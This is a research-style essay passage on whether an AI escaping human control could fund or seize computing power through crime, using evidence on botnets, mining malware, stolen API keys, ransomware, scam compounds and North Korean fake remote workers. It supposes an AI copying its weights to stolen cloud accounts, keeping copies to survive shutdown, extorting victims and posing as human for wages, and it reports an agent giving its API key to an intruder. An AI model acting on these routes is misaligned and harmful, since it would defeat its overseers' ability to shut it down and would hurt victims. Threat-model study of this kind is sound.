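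Slow connections alone are therefore not a strong reason to dismiss a stolen training cluster. Hardware is the bigger obstacle, and the number of infected devices is a poor measure of it because most of a botnet's useful power would be in its few best machines. If 1% of the five million PCs met Agora's requirements, that would be 50,000 machines, far more than any of these experiments used. There is no public count of how many such machines botnets have held, and people who own expensive computers have more reason than most to investigate a slowdown. The experiments avoided this problem because people wanted to take part. Agora rejected most applicants for lack of room.

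### What mining malware has earned

Criminals have already used stolen computing power on a large scale to mine cryptocurrency. Miners race to solve mathematical puzzles that secure a currency's public ledger, and they earn new coins for doing so. Mining suits a botnet better than AI does because it needs little memory and almost no communication between machines, and it earns money directly. It therefore gives a generous estimate of how much work thieves can get from other people's computers.

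Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to early 2019 and identified 1.2 million that mined cryptocurrency or supported mining. Mining malware has to contain or fetch an account to receive the coins. The researchers extracted these accounts and looked up their payments in the public records of mining pools, where miners share work and rewards. They then grouped samples that shared accounts or servers into campaigns, each probably run by one person or group.

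Bitcoin had become almost worthless to these thieves because its legitimate miners use specialised chips that household computers can't compete with. The Bitcoin accounts had earned less than $5,000 in the pools that the researchers could check. Most of the money came from Monero, which is designed to be mined on ordinary processors. The researchers found 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had mined about 741,000 coins, or 4.4% of those in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million at the exchange rates on the days of payment.

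The ten most successful campaigns mined 60% of the coins. One of them, still active in April 2019, had received about $20 million. Campaigns outside the top ten earned about $9,000 on average. Of all campaigns, 90% had mined fewer than 100 coins.

These figures leave out pools that don't publish their payments, including one used by nearly 5,000 of the accounts, so the true total was probably higher. The dollar value also depends heavily on when the thieves sold. One campaign mined almost 33,000 coins that were worth only $53,000 at the time, but would have sold for much more after the price rose.

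Several groups earned millions from stolen processors for years without being stopped. But even though the currency they mined favours ordinary computers, the campaigns together obtained less than 5% of the coins. Larger botnets also ran more risk. Some mining pools banned accounts whose activity looked like a botnet's, and users of criminal forums considered fewer than 2,000 machines a good compromise between income and how long the botnet would last.

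### Stolen access to data centres

Hardware suited to AI is mostly in data centres, whose customers reach it through accounts and passwords. Programs usually connect with an API key, a string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. Anyone with a customer's key for an AI model can use the model at that customer's expense. AI companies generally charge per token, for both the text sent to the model and the text it returns.

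Losses from a stolen API key can mount quickly. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico normally spent $180 a month on AI services. In February 2026, somebody used their key to run up about $82,000 in charges on Google's Gemini models in two days. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has dealt with cases in which thieves started reselling access within minutes of finding a key, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them.

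The best-documented theft was from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A researcher had left AI agents running on a personal cloud server with a faulty login system (METR, 2026). In March 2026 an intruder found the server and got an API key by asking one of the agents for it. Over the next three weeks, the intruder used the key for AI services that would have cost about $600,000.

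Some of the reasons METR took so long to notice are unusual. The model's developer had given METR free credits, so METR had no bill to pay or budget to exceed, and the developer did not offer a spending limit for keys of that type. METR also runs large tests that consume many tokens and often produce spurious error messages, so heavy use looked normal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is the commercial value of the credits, not money METR lost.

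Cruz gives a mid-2026 rental price of about $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s, so the $600,000 would pay for 24 servers, or about 190 chips, for three weeks. Those chips would roughly match the theoretical arithmetic speed of the ten million streaming boxes, and would have the memory and fast connections that the boxes lack. The stolen service may have used less hardware than this, because AI companies charge more than their computing costs. Even so, one key probably gave the intruder more useful AI work than millions of streaming boxes could.

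### The resale market

Thieves can sell stolen access to AI models that they don't use themselves. Unit 42 describes a large grey market of "transfer stations", which sell access to leading models at a fraction of the official price. Many advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers buy credits from the transfer station, which forwards their requests to the AI company using somebody else's key. People buy this access because the best models are expensive and companies restrict where they offer them. Many buyers are ordinary developers who want a lower price, and some may not know that the keys are stolen.

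A station can make tens of millions of requests a day, which costs the victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. The thieves earn less, because they must sell at a discount and share the proceeds with the people who supply the keys. Buyers take risks, since a station may secretly substitute a cheaper model or search their requests for sensitive information.

Keys are plentiful. Thieves find them in badly protected files, and malicious software packages have collected huge numbers from developers' computers. Unit 42 expects the credentials stolen in recent campaigns of this kind to be enough to supply transfer stations for years. METR faced a second attack in May 2026, from hackers who seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the newest models. They relied heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses, but METR found no evidence that they obtained anything confidential.

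### How these thefts end

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can use in a given period. This limits how fast a thief can use computing power but doesn't end the theft, and a large customer's limit may allow hundreds of thousands of dollars of use. A spending limit can end the theft automatically, but many providers don't set one by default because customers dislike having their work interrupted. A thief may therefore be able to continue until somebody looks at the bill. The victim or the provider then cancels the key, which immediately stops all use of it.

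The more a thief takes, the sooner the charges are likely to attract attention. A slow theft may last longer, especially from a customer whose normal use is high and irregular, but it yields less computing power per day. METR's intruder averaged about $29,000 a day. Keeping that up for a year would take about 17 such keys in succession, each with an owner as slow to react as METR was. An operator could spread the use over many keys, as transfer stations do, but would then have to replace them constantly. Defences should improve as victims learn from their losses. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible and begun monitoring for unusual use.

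### Access is not possession

A stolen API key lets a thief use a model but not control it. The AI company keeps the weights, runs the model on its own machines, and can record or refuse requests. The thief can't copy the model to another computer or use the company's chips to run different software. An AI whose own model was available through the service could use a stolen key to run more copies of itself, but every copy would depend on the company it was trying to escape.

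Stealing a cloud account comes closer to owning the computers, since a customer who rents whole machines can usually choose what to run on them. An AI that had its own weights could install them there, much as Karnofsky imagines, or train a new model if the account allowed enough chips. But the cloud provider would still own the hardware and could shut the machines down over an unpaid or disputed bill. To survive a shutdown, the AI would need copies elsewhere and a way to replace the lost computing power.

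Some benefits last after the provider cancels the key or closes the account. A thief keeps any code and research the model produced, along with any money from reselling access. Unit 42 warns that states could use transfer stations to collect a leading model's answers and train their own models on them much more cheaply than usual. An AI could try the same, but it would need other hardware for training.

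## How much have ransomware groups earned?

A thief who can't keep control of stolen computers could steal money and rent computers instead. Ransomware groups are some of the clearest evidence of how much a small team can collect this way, because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which analysts can often trace. Known groups have together received between about $0.6 billion and $1.25 billion a year since 2021, and a few of the most successful have each received more than $100 million in a single year. These figures are gross income, so they overstate what the groups kept.

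### The yearly totals

The totals come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments through the public ledger and links addresses to people. It identifies addresses that ransomware groups control and adds up the payments into them. This works fairly well because anyone can read bitcoin's ledger and, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), ransomware groups still mostly use bitcoin.

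Chainalysis counts a payment only once somebody has connected the receiving address to an attack. That can take years if the victim keeps quiet, so it usually raises its totals later. The table combines its figures with those in Schneier on Security's *Ransomware Payments Are Down* and ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

| Year of payment | First estimate | Later estimate |
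|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $602 million | $765.6 million after a year, and more since |
| 2022 | $456.8 million | About $566 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | Chainalysis expects about $900 million or more |

Ransomware groups' income was probably flat in 2025, after a real drop from the 2023 peak. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports an 8% fall in 2025, but it compares a new estimate for 2025 with a 2024 estimate that had already had a year of upward revision. The first estimates for the two years are almost equal. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* notes that the fall will become a rise of just under 1% if the 2025 total reaches $900 million.

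Evidence for 2026 is still partial. The FBI estimates that one group, ShinyHunters, had extorted more than $70 million by October, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026). *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, reports an average payment of about $1.03 million and a median of $400,000 in its own cases in the third quarter. In the previous quarter, the average was $1.88 million and the median was $150,000. A few law firms had paid very large sums, which can raise the average greatly even when the typical payment does not change.

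### Who shares a ransom

Many groups use a model called "ransomware as a service". The developers write the malware and run the websites for negotiating with victims and publishing stolen data. Affiliates use the malware to carry out attacks and share the ransom with the developers. Some affiliates break into networks themselves, while others buy access from criminals who have already broken in, called initial access brokers. Negotiators then haggle with the victim, and launderers disguise where the money came from.

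The affiliate usually gets most of the ransom. According to US prosecutors, LockBit affiliates kept about 80% of each payment and the group's administrator took 20%. The administrator can still earn more in total than an affiliate, by collecting a share from all of them. Prosecutors allege that LockBit's administrator received at least $100 million.

Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to access brokers in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware groups received. Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets, told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Automation and huge collections of stolen passwords had flooded the market with cheap access, much of which was of limited use. Access with high privileges, such as control over a company's whole network, still sells for more.

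Getting into one particular organisation can cost much more. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that a member of the Medusa group offered a BBC employee 15% of a future ransom, and then 25%, for access through his work computer. Even so, the low average price suggests that break-ins are not scarce. An AI that could break into ordinary networks by itself would save a few hundred dollars per victim but would still have to persuade the victim to pay.

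Negotiating a ransom can take weeks. A group called Kairos stole two terabytes of files from a small US county government and first demanded $3 million. It settled for $1 million after 28 days of negotiation, according to SC Media's *US government agency pays $1 million to data extortion group Kairos* (2026).

### Conti, a criminal firm

The most complete information on a ransomware group's finances comes from Conti. Chainalysis ranked it as the highest-earning group of 2021, with at least $180 million. In February 2022, Conti announced its support for the Russian government as Russia invaded Ukraine. Within days, someone who sided with Ukraine published tens of thousands of the group's internal messages.

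Conti looked much like a mid-sized software company. The journalist Brian Krebs analysed the messages for his site, Krebs on Security, and found that the group had between 65 and just over 100 salaried staff at a time. Programmers wrote the malware, testers checked whether security products would detect it, and administrators maintained the servers. Other teams took rival software apart or broke into victims' networks. Most employees worked a five-day week for $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

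The security company Check Point found that Conti also had a human resources department, which searched CVs on a Russian job site. Some recruits did not know they were joining a criminal group. Managers reviewed employees' performance, fined some for poor work and paid bonuses to others. Negotiators received a commission of 0.5% to 1% of the ransom.

A hundred employees earning $2,000 a month would cost $2.4 million a year, little more than 1% of Conti's income in 2021. BreachQuest, another security company, estimated that Conti's wages, tools and outside services cost about $6 million a year. Some purchases cost Conti more because it was a criminal group. Conti set aside about $60,000 to obtain a licence for Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security, and about half of that apparently went to a legitimate company that bought the licence on Conti's behalf.

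The messages don't fully show where the rest of the money went, but ordinary employees received little of it and complained about dull work and late pay. In August 2021, a disgruntled associate who said he had received only $1,500 published Conti's training manuals. In February 2022, shortly before the main leak, a manager told employees that the boss had gone into hiding and that there was no money for salaries, and asked them to take two or three months off. A group can therefore receive $180 million in a year and still fail to pay its staff if one or two people control the funds.

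An AI could do much of the work that Conti's programmers and testers did. Their wages were a small part of the group's income, so replacing them would have saved only a few million dollars. The larger benefit would have been that fewer people could leak the group's secrets. A newer group, The Gentlemen, already needs fewer people. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the group's leaked chats show about nine core operators using AI-assisted tools and working with a wider network of affiliates. Check Point counts it among the three largest groups.

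### Why more attacks did not bring in more money

Ransomware groups list victims on "leak sites", where they threaten to publish stolen data. The tracking service eCrime.ch counted 50% more victims on these sites in 2025 than in 2024. Chainalysis estimates that the share of victims who paid fell from about 63% to 28% over the same period. Together, these figures imply that the number of payments fell by about a third. Total income stayed roughly level because the victims who paid gave more, with the median payment rising from $12,738 to $59,556.

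The payment rate may have fallen less than that. In Coveware's cases, which Veeam reports by quarter, an average of about 30% of victims paid in 2024 and 24% in 2025. At those rates, 50% more attacks would have led to about 20% more payments. Leak sites are also unreliable. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from other groups' sites, which would exaggerate the growth in attacks and make the payment rate look too low.

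The share of victims who pay also depends on which victims a survey includes. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average for the previous four years. In Coveware's cases, only 15% of victims whose data had been stolen but not encrypted paid in the second quarter of 2026. Stealing data is quicker than encrypting a network and less likely to be detected, but it gives the attacker less leverage, because a victim can immediately test a decryption key but can't verify that every copy of a stolen file has been deleted.

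Victims have learned that paying doesn't guarantee a group will delete their data. When police seized LockBit's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid, which the group had promised to delete. Paying also usually doesn't remove a company's legal duty to report a breach, and better backups let more companies restore their systems without a decryption key. In Coveware's data, the overall share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose only slightly in the third.

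The CL0P group's campaigns are the nearest thing to a test of whether more victims bring in more money. The group repeatedly bought a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, and used it to steal data from many organisations at once. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates the results. The last column is simple multiplication.

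| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases | — |

The MOVEit campaign affected about 20 times as many organisations as GoAnywhere but probably led to only two or three times as many payments. Coveware still predicted in July 2023 that CL0P might earn $75 million to $100 million from it, mostly from a handful of victims who paid very large ransoms. In 2025 CL0P used a flaw in Oracle's business software to steal sensitive data that victims could not easily identify for themselves. This should have put them under more pressure to pay, but Coveware recorded one of the weakest responses to any CL0P campaign.

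Corsin Camichel, who founded eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were moving from large, conspicuous intrusions to small and medium-sized businesses, which they assume pay faster. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the higher median payment to a greater focus on large victims. Both may be partly right, since a group can attack many small firms but earn most of its money from a few large ones. In Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, about three quarters of the victims were organisations with 11 to 10,000 employees.

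A new entrant therefore can't expect its income to grow in proportion to its attacks. It would compete for the same victims as dozens of other groups. As many as 85 groups were active in 2025, and their average income was less than $10 million, although the largest earned far more than the rest. Every wave of attacks also gives companies and their lawyers more practice in refusing to pay. An AI could run far more attacks in parallel than a human group, but extorting thousands of firms at once would speed up this learning, so its initial payment rate wouldn't reliably predict its later income.

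### Could a better attacker choose richer victims?

If attacking more victims doesn't help much, a very capable attacker might do better by attacking a few rich ones. The largest known ransom supports this. The security company Zscaler reported that a group called Dark Angels received $75 million from a single company in early 2024, and Chainalysis confirmed the payment. It was more than 8% of all the payments Chainalysis has traced for the year. Dark Angels usually attacks one large company at a time and doesn't depend on affiliates, so a small team can evidently earn a great deal from few victims.

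The previous record was about $40 million, which the insurer CNA Financial reportedly paid in 2021. Other large payments may be secret. Several victims named in leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data from law firms, had paid to keep their breaches out of the news. The largest known payment is therefore a lower limit on the most that attackers have earned from one victim.

But rich victims are also harder to extort. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (Coveware, 2025) found that the market had split between cheap attacks on mid-sized companies and costly, targeted ones on large enterprises. The Akira group took the first approach, making lower demands but getting paid more often than average. By late 2026 large companies had become less willing to pay millions of dollars when their systems still worked.

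Severe damage does not guarantee payment. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay after a 2023 attack that it estimated cost it more than $100 million. A 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused about $2.5 billion in economic damage, roughly three times the total ransoms traced that year.

A more capable attacker could earn more by finding more sensitive data, disabling backups more reliably and judging better which companies would pay. A few payments the size of the $75 million Dark Angels ransom would make it rich. There is less evidence that it could collect such payments indefinitely. Ten in one year would come close to the total ransomware payments traced for 2025, and would give every large company reason to prepare for more attacks.

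### The price of dishonest partners

Criminals can't take each other to court, so an affiliate has to trust the group that collects the ransom. That trust can be costly, as the attack on Change Healthcare shows. In February 2024 an affiliate of the BlackCat group attacked the company, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, and disrupted medical payments across the country. Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, paid about $22 million in bitcoin.

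BlackCat advertised shares of up to 90% for affiliates who brought in large ransoms. A 90% share would have given the affiliate $19.8 million, but he complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat's administrators had kept the whole ransom and closed his account. BlackCat then put a fake police seizure notice on its website and disappeared.

The risk of such a theft reduces what a partnership is worth. If an affiliate thinks there is a one in ten chance that the group will keep the whole ransom, an 80% share is worth only 72% of the ransom on average. Affiliates can try to protect themselves by working only with established groups, but BlackCat was one of the best established. Criminals who do everything themselves avoid this risk but have to supply all the skills and infrastructure.

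UnitedHealth didn't get what it paid for either. The affiliate claimed that he still had the stolen data, and in April a different group, RansomHub, threatened to release it unless the company paid again. The dispute between the criminals gave later victims another reason not to pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a similar problem after an attack on the software company Klue in June 2026. Somebody reportedly paid the attackers to delete data about Klue's customers, but a separate criminal group had samples of it.

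Disputes also expose how groups operate. The Gentlemen grew out of a quarrel within the network of another group, Qilin, and an affiliate later revealed details of the new group's methods (Infosecurity Magazine, *Ransomware Affiliate Exposes Details of 'The Gentlemen' Operation*). Victims' own helpers can be disloyal too. In July 2026, a US court sentenced a negotiator to 70 months in prison for working with BlackCat while representing its victims (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months after he just helped infect victims*).

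An AI that worked only with copies of itself might avoid being cheated by an affiliate, but its victims would still have to decide whether to believe its promises. Established groups have a record of how they price ransoms and whether their decryption keys work. Veeam advises companies to be slower and more sceptical with attackers who have no such record, so a newcomer may find it harder to get paid even after a successful attack.

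## How much labour does large-scale fraud need?

The ransomware group Conti took in at least $180 million in 2021 with about a hundred salaried staff. Online investment fraud costs victims far more than ransomware does, but it has relied on hundreds of thousands of workers, many held by force, to talk to victims. An AI that could hold those conversations would therefore save much more labour in fraud than in ransomware.

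### How much victims lose

Americans and a smaller number of foreign victims reported $20.9 billion in losses from online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for $8.65 billion of this, including $7.2 billion from schemes involving cryptocurrency. Business email compromise (BEC) accounted for $3.05 billion. Losses to investment fraud had nearly doubled since 2023, while losses to BEC had stayed close to $3 billion a year.

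In July 2026, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) put 2025 scam losses in East Asia, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*. The estimate two years earlier was $18 billion to $37 billion, but UNODC (2024) said that figure covered only East and South-East Asia. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from counting more countries.

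Criminals receive less than their victims lose, partly because banks stop some payments. In 2025 an FBI team tried to freeze $1.16 billion across 3,900 cases and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%. Victims had probably reported these cases unusually quickly, so the share for all fraud is likely lower. Fake trading websites can also inflate the losses that victims report. Someone who paid in $50,000 and saw a balance of $200,000 may feel that they lost $200,000.

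Surveys of victims can also overstate losses because a single exaggerated answer can inflate the whole estimate, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that claim alone adds $50 to the average loss per person, or $10 billion across a population of 200 million. Other answers can't cancel out the exaggeration, because nobody reports a negative loss. The FBI avoids this error by adding up complaints instead of extrapolating from a sample, but an estimate for a whole region usually has to allow for unreported losses.

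In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and colleagues separated criminals' income from victims' losses and the cost of defence. In one of their examples, a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

Complaint data can also leave out most of the money lost to a crime. IC3 recorded $32 million in ransomware losses in 2025, while Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransom payments worldwide. Some victims told the FBI about an attack without saying how much they lost, and others never reported theirs to IC3.

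### Where the work goes

The average reported loss in 2025 was about $123,000 for business email compromise (BEC) and $117,000 for cryptocurrency investment fraud, but the two require very different amounts of work. BEC can succeed with one convincing email sent when a payment is due. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri about to complete a property purchase received bank details that appeared to come from the company handling the sale, and sent more than $1.3 million to the wrong account.

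Investment fraud usually takes much longer. The FBI describes the typical sequence:

1. Scammers contact people through text messages, social media, advertisements or dating apps. Most people presumably ignore them, so they have to try many.
2. They move anyone who replies to a private messaging app and build up trust, often by introducing the victim to a group of supposedly experienced investors.
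3. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which shows invented profits. The scammers encourage larger investments and may offer loans.
4. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

The second and third steps need the most labour. Each victim expects prompt replies, sometimes for weeks, in their own language and from someone who remembers earlier conversations. A victim who asks for a voice or video call also expects to see or hear a person who matches the photographs. Other people have to run the accounts that receive the money. The fraud can be convincing. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of it, and 78% of them had not realised.

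### Income per worker

Much of this work takes place in scam compounds, guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online fraud. When UN Geneva reported the UN's 2023 estimates, it acknowledged that the number of workers is uncertain because the sites are secret and official monitoring is incomplete. The estimates suggested that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under coercion. By July 2026, the UN's migration agency put the number across Asia at 300,000 (Shelton, 2026, *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing*).

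There are two useful estimates of income. The Diplomat's *UN Report Details Massive Scale of Southeast Asia’s ‘Scamdemic’* (2023) gives UNODC's figure for one unnamed country on the Mekong river, which starts at $7.5 billion a year. In April 2025 UNODC estimated that hundreds of scam centres were making just under $40 billion a year in profit, as Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals* records. Dividing these sums by the workforce gives a rough range:

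| Annual income | Assumed workforce | Income per worker |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 billion, one country | 120,000, if the country is Myanmar | $62,500 |
| $7.5 billion, one country | 100,000, if the country is Cambodia | $75,000 |
| $40 billion, whole region | 300,000, coerced workers only | $133,000 |
| $40 billion, whole region | 600,000, if half the workers are there willingly | $67,000 |

A worker therefore brings in roughly $60,000 to $130,000 a year, most of which goes to the people who run the compound. The true range could be wider, because the first two rows use the bottom of UNODC's estimate and the last two combine income published in 2025 with a workforce counted in 2026. If the $40 billion is profit, gross income was higher.

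Conti's income in 2021 was about $1.8 million per salaried employee, although this headcount excludes the affiliates who carried out attacks. At the rates in the table, a scam operation would need roughly 1,400 to 2,900 workers to earn as much as Conti.

### Buildings, guards and officials

An operation of that size needs a physical base. UNODC found criminal groups working from casino compounds, border areas and special economic zones, where normal business rules are often relaxed. Others used hotels and the premises of registered companies, and The Diplomat quotes UNODC saying they operated "in a remarkably open way". Fortune (2026) reports that there are hundreds of compounds across South-East Asia.

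Compounds also need people who never speak to a victim. Recruiters advertise ordinary jobs abroad and bring applicants through transit hubs in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Traffickers take away their travel documents, and guards keep them inside. A UN human rights investigation found that workers suffered torture and sexual abuse (UN Geneva, 2026). *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that smugglers supply some sites with satellite equipment. The same networks sell money laundering, trafficking and stolen data to different gangs, so a new compound does not have to organise everything itself.

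None of this would last long if local officials enforced the law. UNODC calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region and says gangs look for places with weak regulation. Some have moved from Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa under recent police pressure.

The largest known case involves the Prince Group, a multinational conglomerate based in Cambodia. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that he directed compounds across Cambodia where people held against their will stole billions of dollars through investment fraud. They also asked a court to order the forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. The coins had been in unhosted wallets, which the owner controls directly instead of through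 an exchange.

That sum is more than 80 times what Conti received in 2021, but it is based on a price of about $118,000 per bitcoin and doesn't show how much the victims paid. If the group had acquired the coins at $20,000 each, for example, they would have cost it about $2.5 billion.

Chen was at large when prosecutors charged him. In January 2026, Cambodia's interior ministry announced that it had arrested him and extradited him to China. Other alleged bosses were also sent from Cambodia to China in the year to July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Online scam losses in Asia-Pacific region up to $147 billion in 2025* (the figure is in Singapore dollars). UNODC says that many operations have continued without their leaders.

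If the allegations are true, online fraud can produce enough wealth to buy a lot of computing power. But Chen started with more than an internet connection. He had a large company, property and a captive workforce, and he still could not keep the bitcoin out of reach of American prosecutors.

### When software does the talking

An AI that could build trust with victims by itself would not need to house or imprison workers to do it. It would not need most of the buildings, guards and recruiters, and it would depend much less on officials ignoring the operation. This matters more than the saving in wages, since compounds already pay many of their workers little or nothing.

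Criminals have begun to automate parts of the work. The FBI says that investment scammers use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. They also use cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities. In 2025, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The share was 7% for investment fraud and 1% for BEC. Many victims can't tell that they are talking to software, so these figures miss some cases. But IC3 applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, so the figures may also include scams that merely promised profits from AI.

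Chainalysis searched public ledgers for payments from scammers to companies that sell AI tools. Scam operations that made such payments took in an average of $3.2 million, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that AI has removed a limit on fraud, because scammers once needed trained staff for every long conversation and could handle only as many victims as their staff had time for. This fits the finding that operations with AI links received 35.1 transfers a day, about nine times as many as those without.

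But larger and better-organised operations may be more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose large operations earn $4 million each, small ones earn $400,000, and AI makes no difference to either. If 78% of the buyers are large, compared with 9% of the non-buyers, the buyers will average $3.2 million and the non-buyers about $720,000. This invented example reproduces almost the whole gap without any benefit from AI. Busy operations also make more payments, so analysts have more chances to find a link to an AI company.

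A better test would follow the same operations before and after they bought the tools, or compare operations that were equally large beforehand. Chainalysis's averages can't separate the two explanations. Judging by these averages, operations with AI links earned only about half as much per transfer, as we would expect if they reached more people with smaller sums to lose.

Scam operations are still recruiting, which is some evidence that software has not yet replaced the workers who talk to victims. The migration agency says the number of people forced into scam work is rising sharply. UNODC found that AI translation had made it easier to reach new victims, yet recruiters were still advertising for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. Translation may so far have made each worker more productive, which gives compounds a reason to hire more. UNODC expects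 gangs to adopt AI agents that find and manipulate victims with less supervision.

Even a compound worker's income could support growth for an AI working alone. Renting one B200 chip costs about $55,000 a year at the mid-2026 price Cruz gave. An AI copy that brought in $60,000 a year would roughly cover that rent, and if the model fits on a single chip, that chip can usually handle many text conversations at once. This meets Karnofsky's condition that each copy earn more than it costs, at least before laundering costs. As with ransomware, though, income might not keep pace with the number of copies, especially once messaging companies began closing the copies' accounts.

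Some work would still need people. Receiving money through a bank normally requires an account in a real person's name, so fraudsters use money mules, people whose accounts or identities are used to move criminal proceeds. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank at first, though someone may still have to exchange it for ordinary money. Live video calls need people less than they once did because software can now imitate a face and voice, but the FBI has seen fake job applicants whose lip movements did not match their speech.

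The Missouri fraud failed at this step. The FBI had the receiving account frozen and found that its owner was a victim of another scam, whose organisers had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April 2025, fraudsters tricked an Oregon city government into sending more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank remembered the earlier warning and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

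## What has North Korea earned from fake employees and crypto theft?

North Korean programmers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, do the work, and pass most of their wages to the state. This is the closest human precedent for an AI that poses as a person and earns a salary. North Korean hackers also steal cryptocurrency, which brings in more money but much less steadily. Together, the two earned roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2024.

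### From a false name to a salary

The workers hide their nationality because UN sanctions required countries to send home any North Koreans earning money on their territory by the end of 2019. American court cases describe a scheme with four stages:

1. The worker takes on a false identity, often one stolen from a real American.
2. Under that name, the worker applies for a remote job, usually in software.
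3. The employer posts a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home. A local helper receives it and sets it up so that the worker can control it from abroad. A home that holds many such computers is known as a laptop farm.
4. The employer pays wages into an account controlled by a helper, who sends most of the money overseas.

The worker then has to do the job well enough to keep it. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the most detailed public account of these workers, describes one team based in Laos. An American software company employed developers from this team for eight years, while another American firm soon dismissed a member who missed his deadlines. Another member became a senior leader at an American start-up and commissioned up to $250,000 of work for the company, some of it from his North Korean colleagues.

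### Income per worker

The UN Panel of Experts, which monitored sanctions on North Korea until 2024, estimated that about 3,000 North Korean IT workers abroad and 1,000 at home earned a total of $250 million to $600 million a year, according to Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. That averages $62,500 to $150,000 per worker.

Eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the Panel's work. It estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. It also estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of them were working abroad in early 2025 and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea.

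These figures are hard to reconcile with the team's reported average wage of $10,000 a month. At that wage, the whole workforce would earn only $174 million to $384 million a year. The team describes its headcount as conservative, so it may have missed many workers. Some workers also earn far more than the average. One manager in Russia set monthly targets of $3,500 to $100,000 per person.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *N. Korea* (2024) quotes another UN Panel figure, of $15,000 to $60,000 a month for each worker abroad. This can't be typical, because 3,000 workers would then earn $540 million a year at the bottom of the range and more than $2 billion at the top. A second team in Laos earned just over $2.5 million in five years. The monitors name six of its workers, which implies an average of at most about $83,000 each per year.

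A rough figure of $100,000 a year per worker therefore seems reasonable. It falls within the range for scam compound workers, and a worker who kept all of it could pay almost twice the rent of a B200 chip. But the North Koreans have to hand over about half of their income to the organisations that sent them, and after other payments some keep only 5% to 10%.

The workers earn much of this income because they use false identities. A Russian company that knew it was hiring North Koreans agreed to pay 25 IT workers an average of at least $1,200 a month, about an eighth of the usual wage. An AI would have a similar reason to pass as human, because an employer who knew it was software would probably expect to pay much less.

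### What the helpers do

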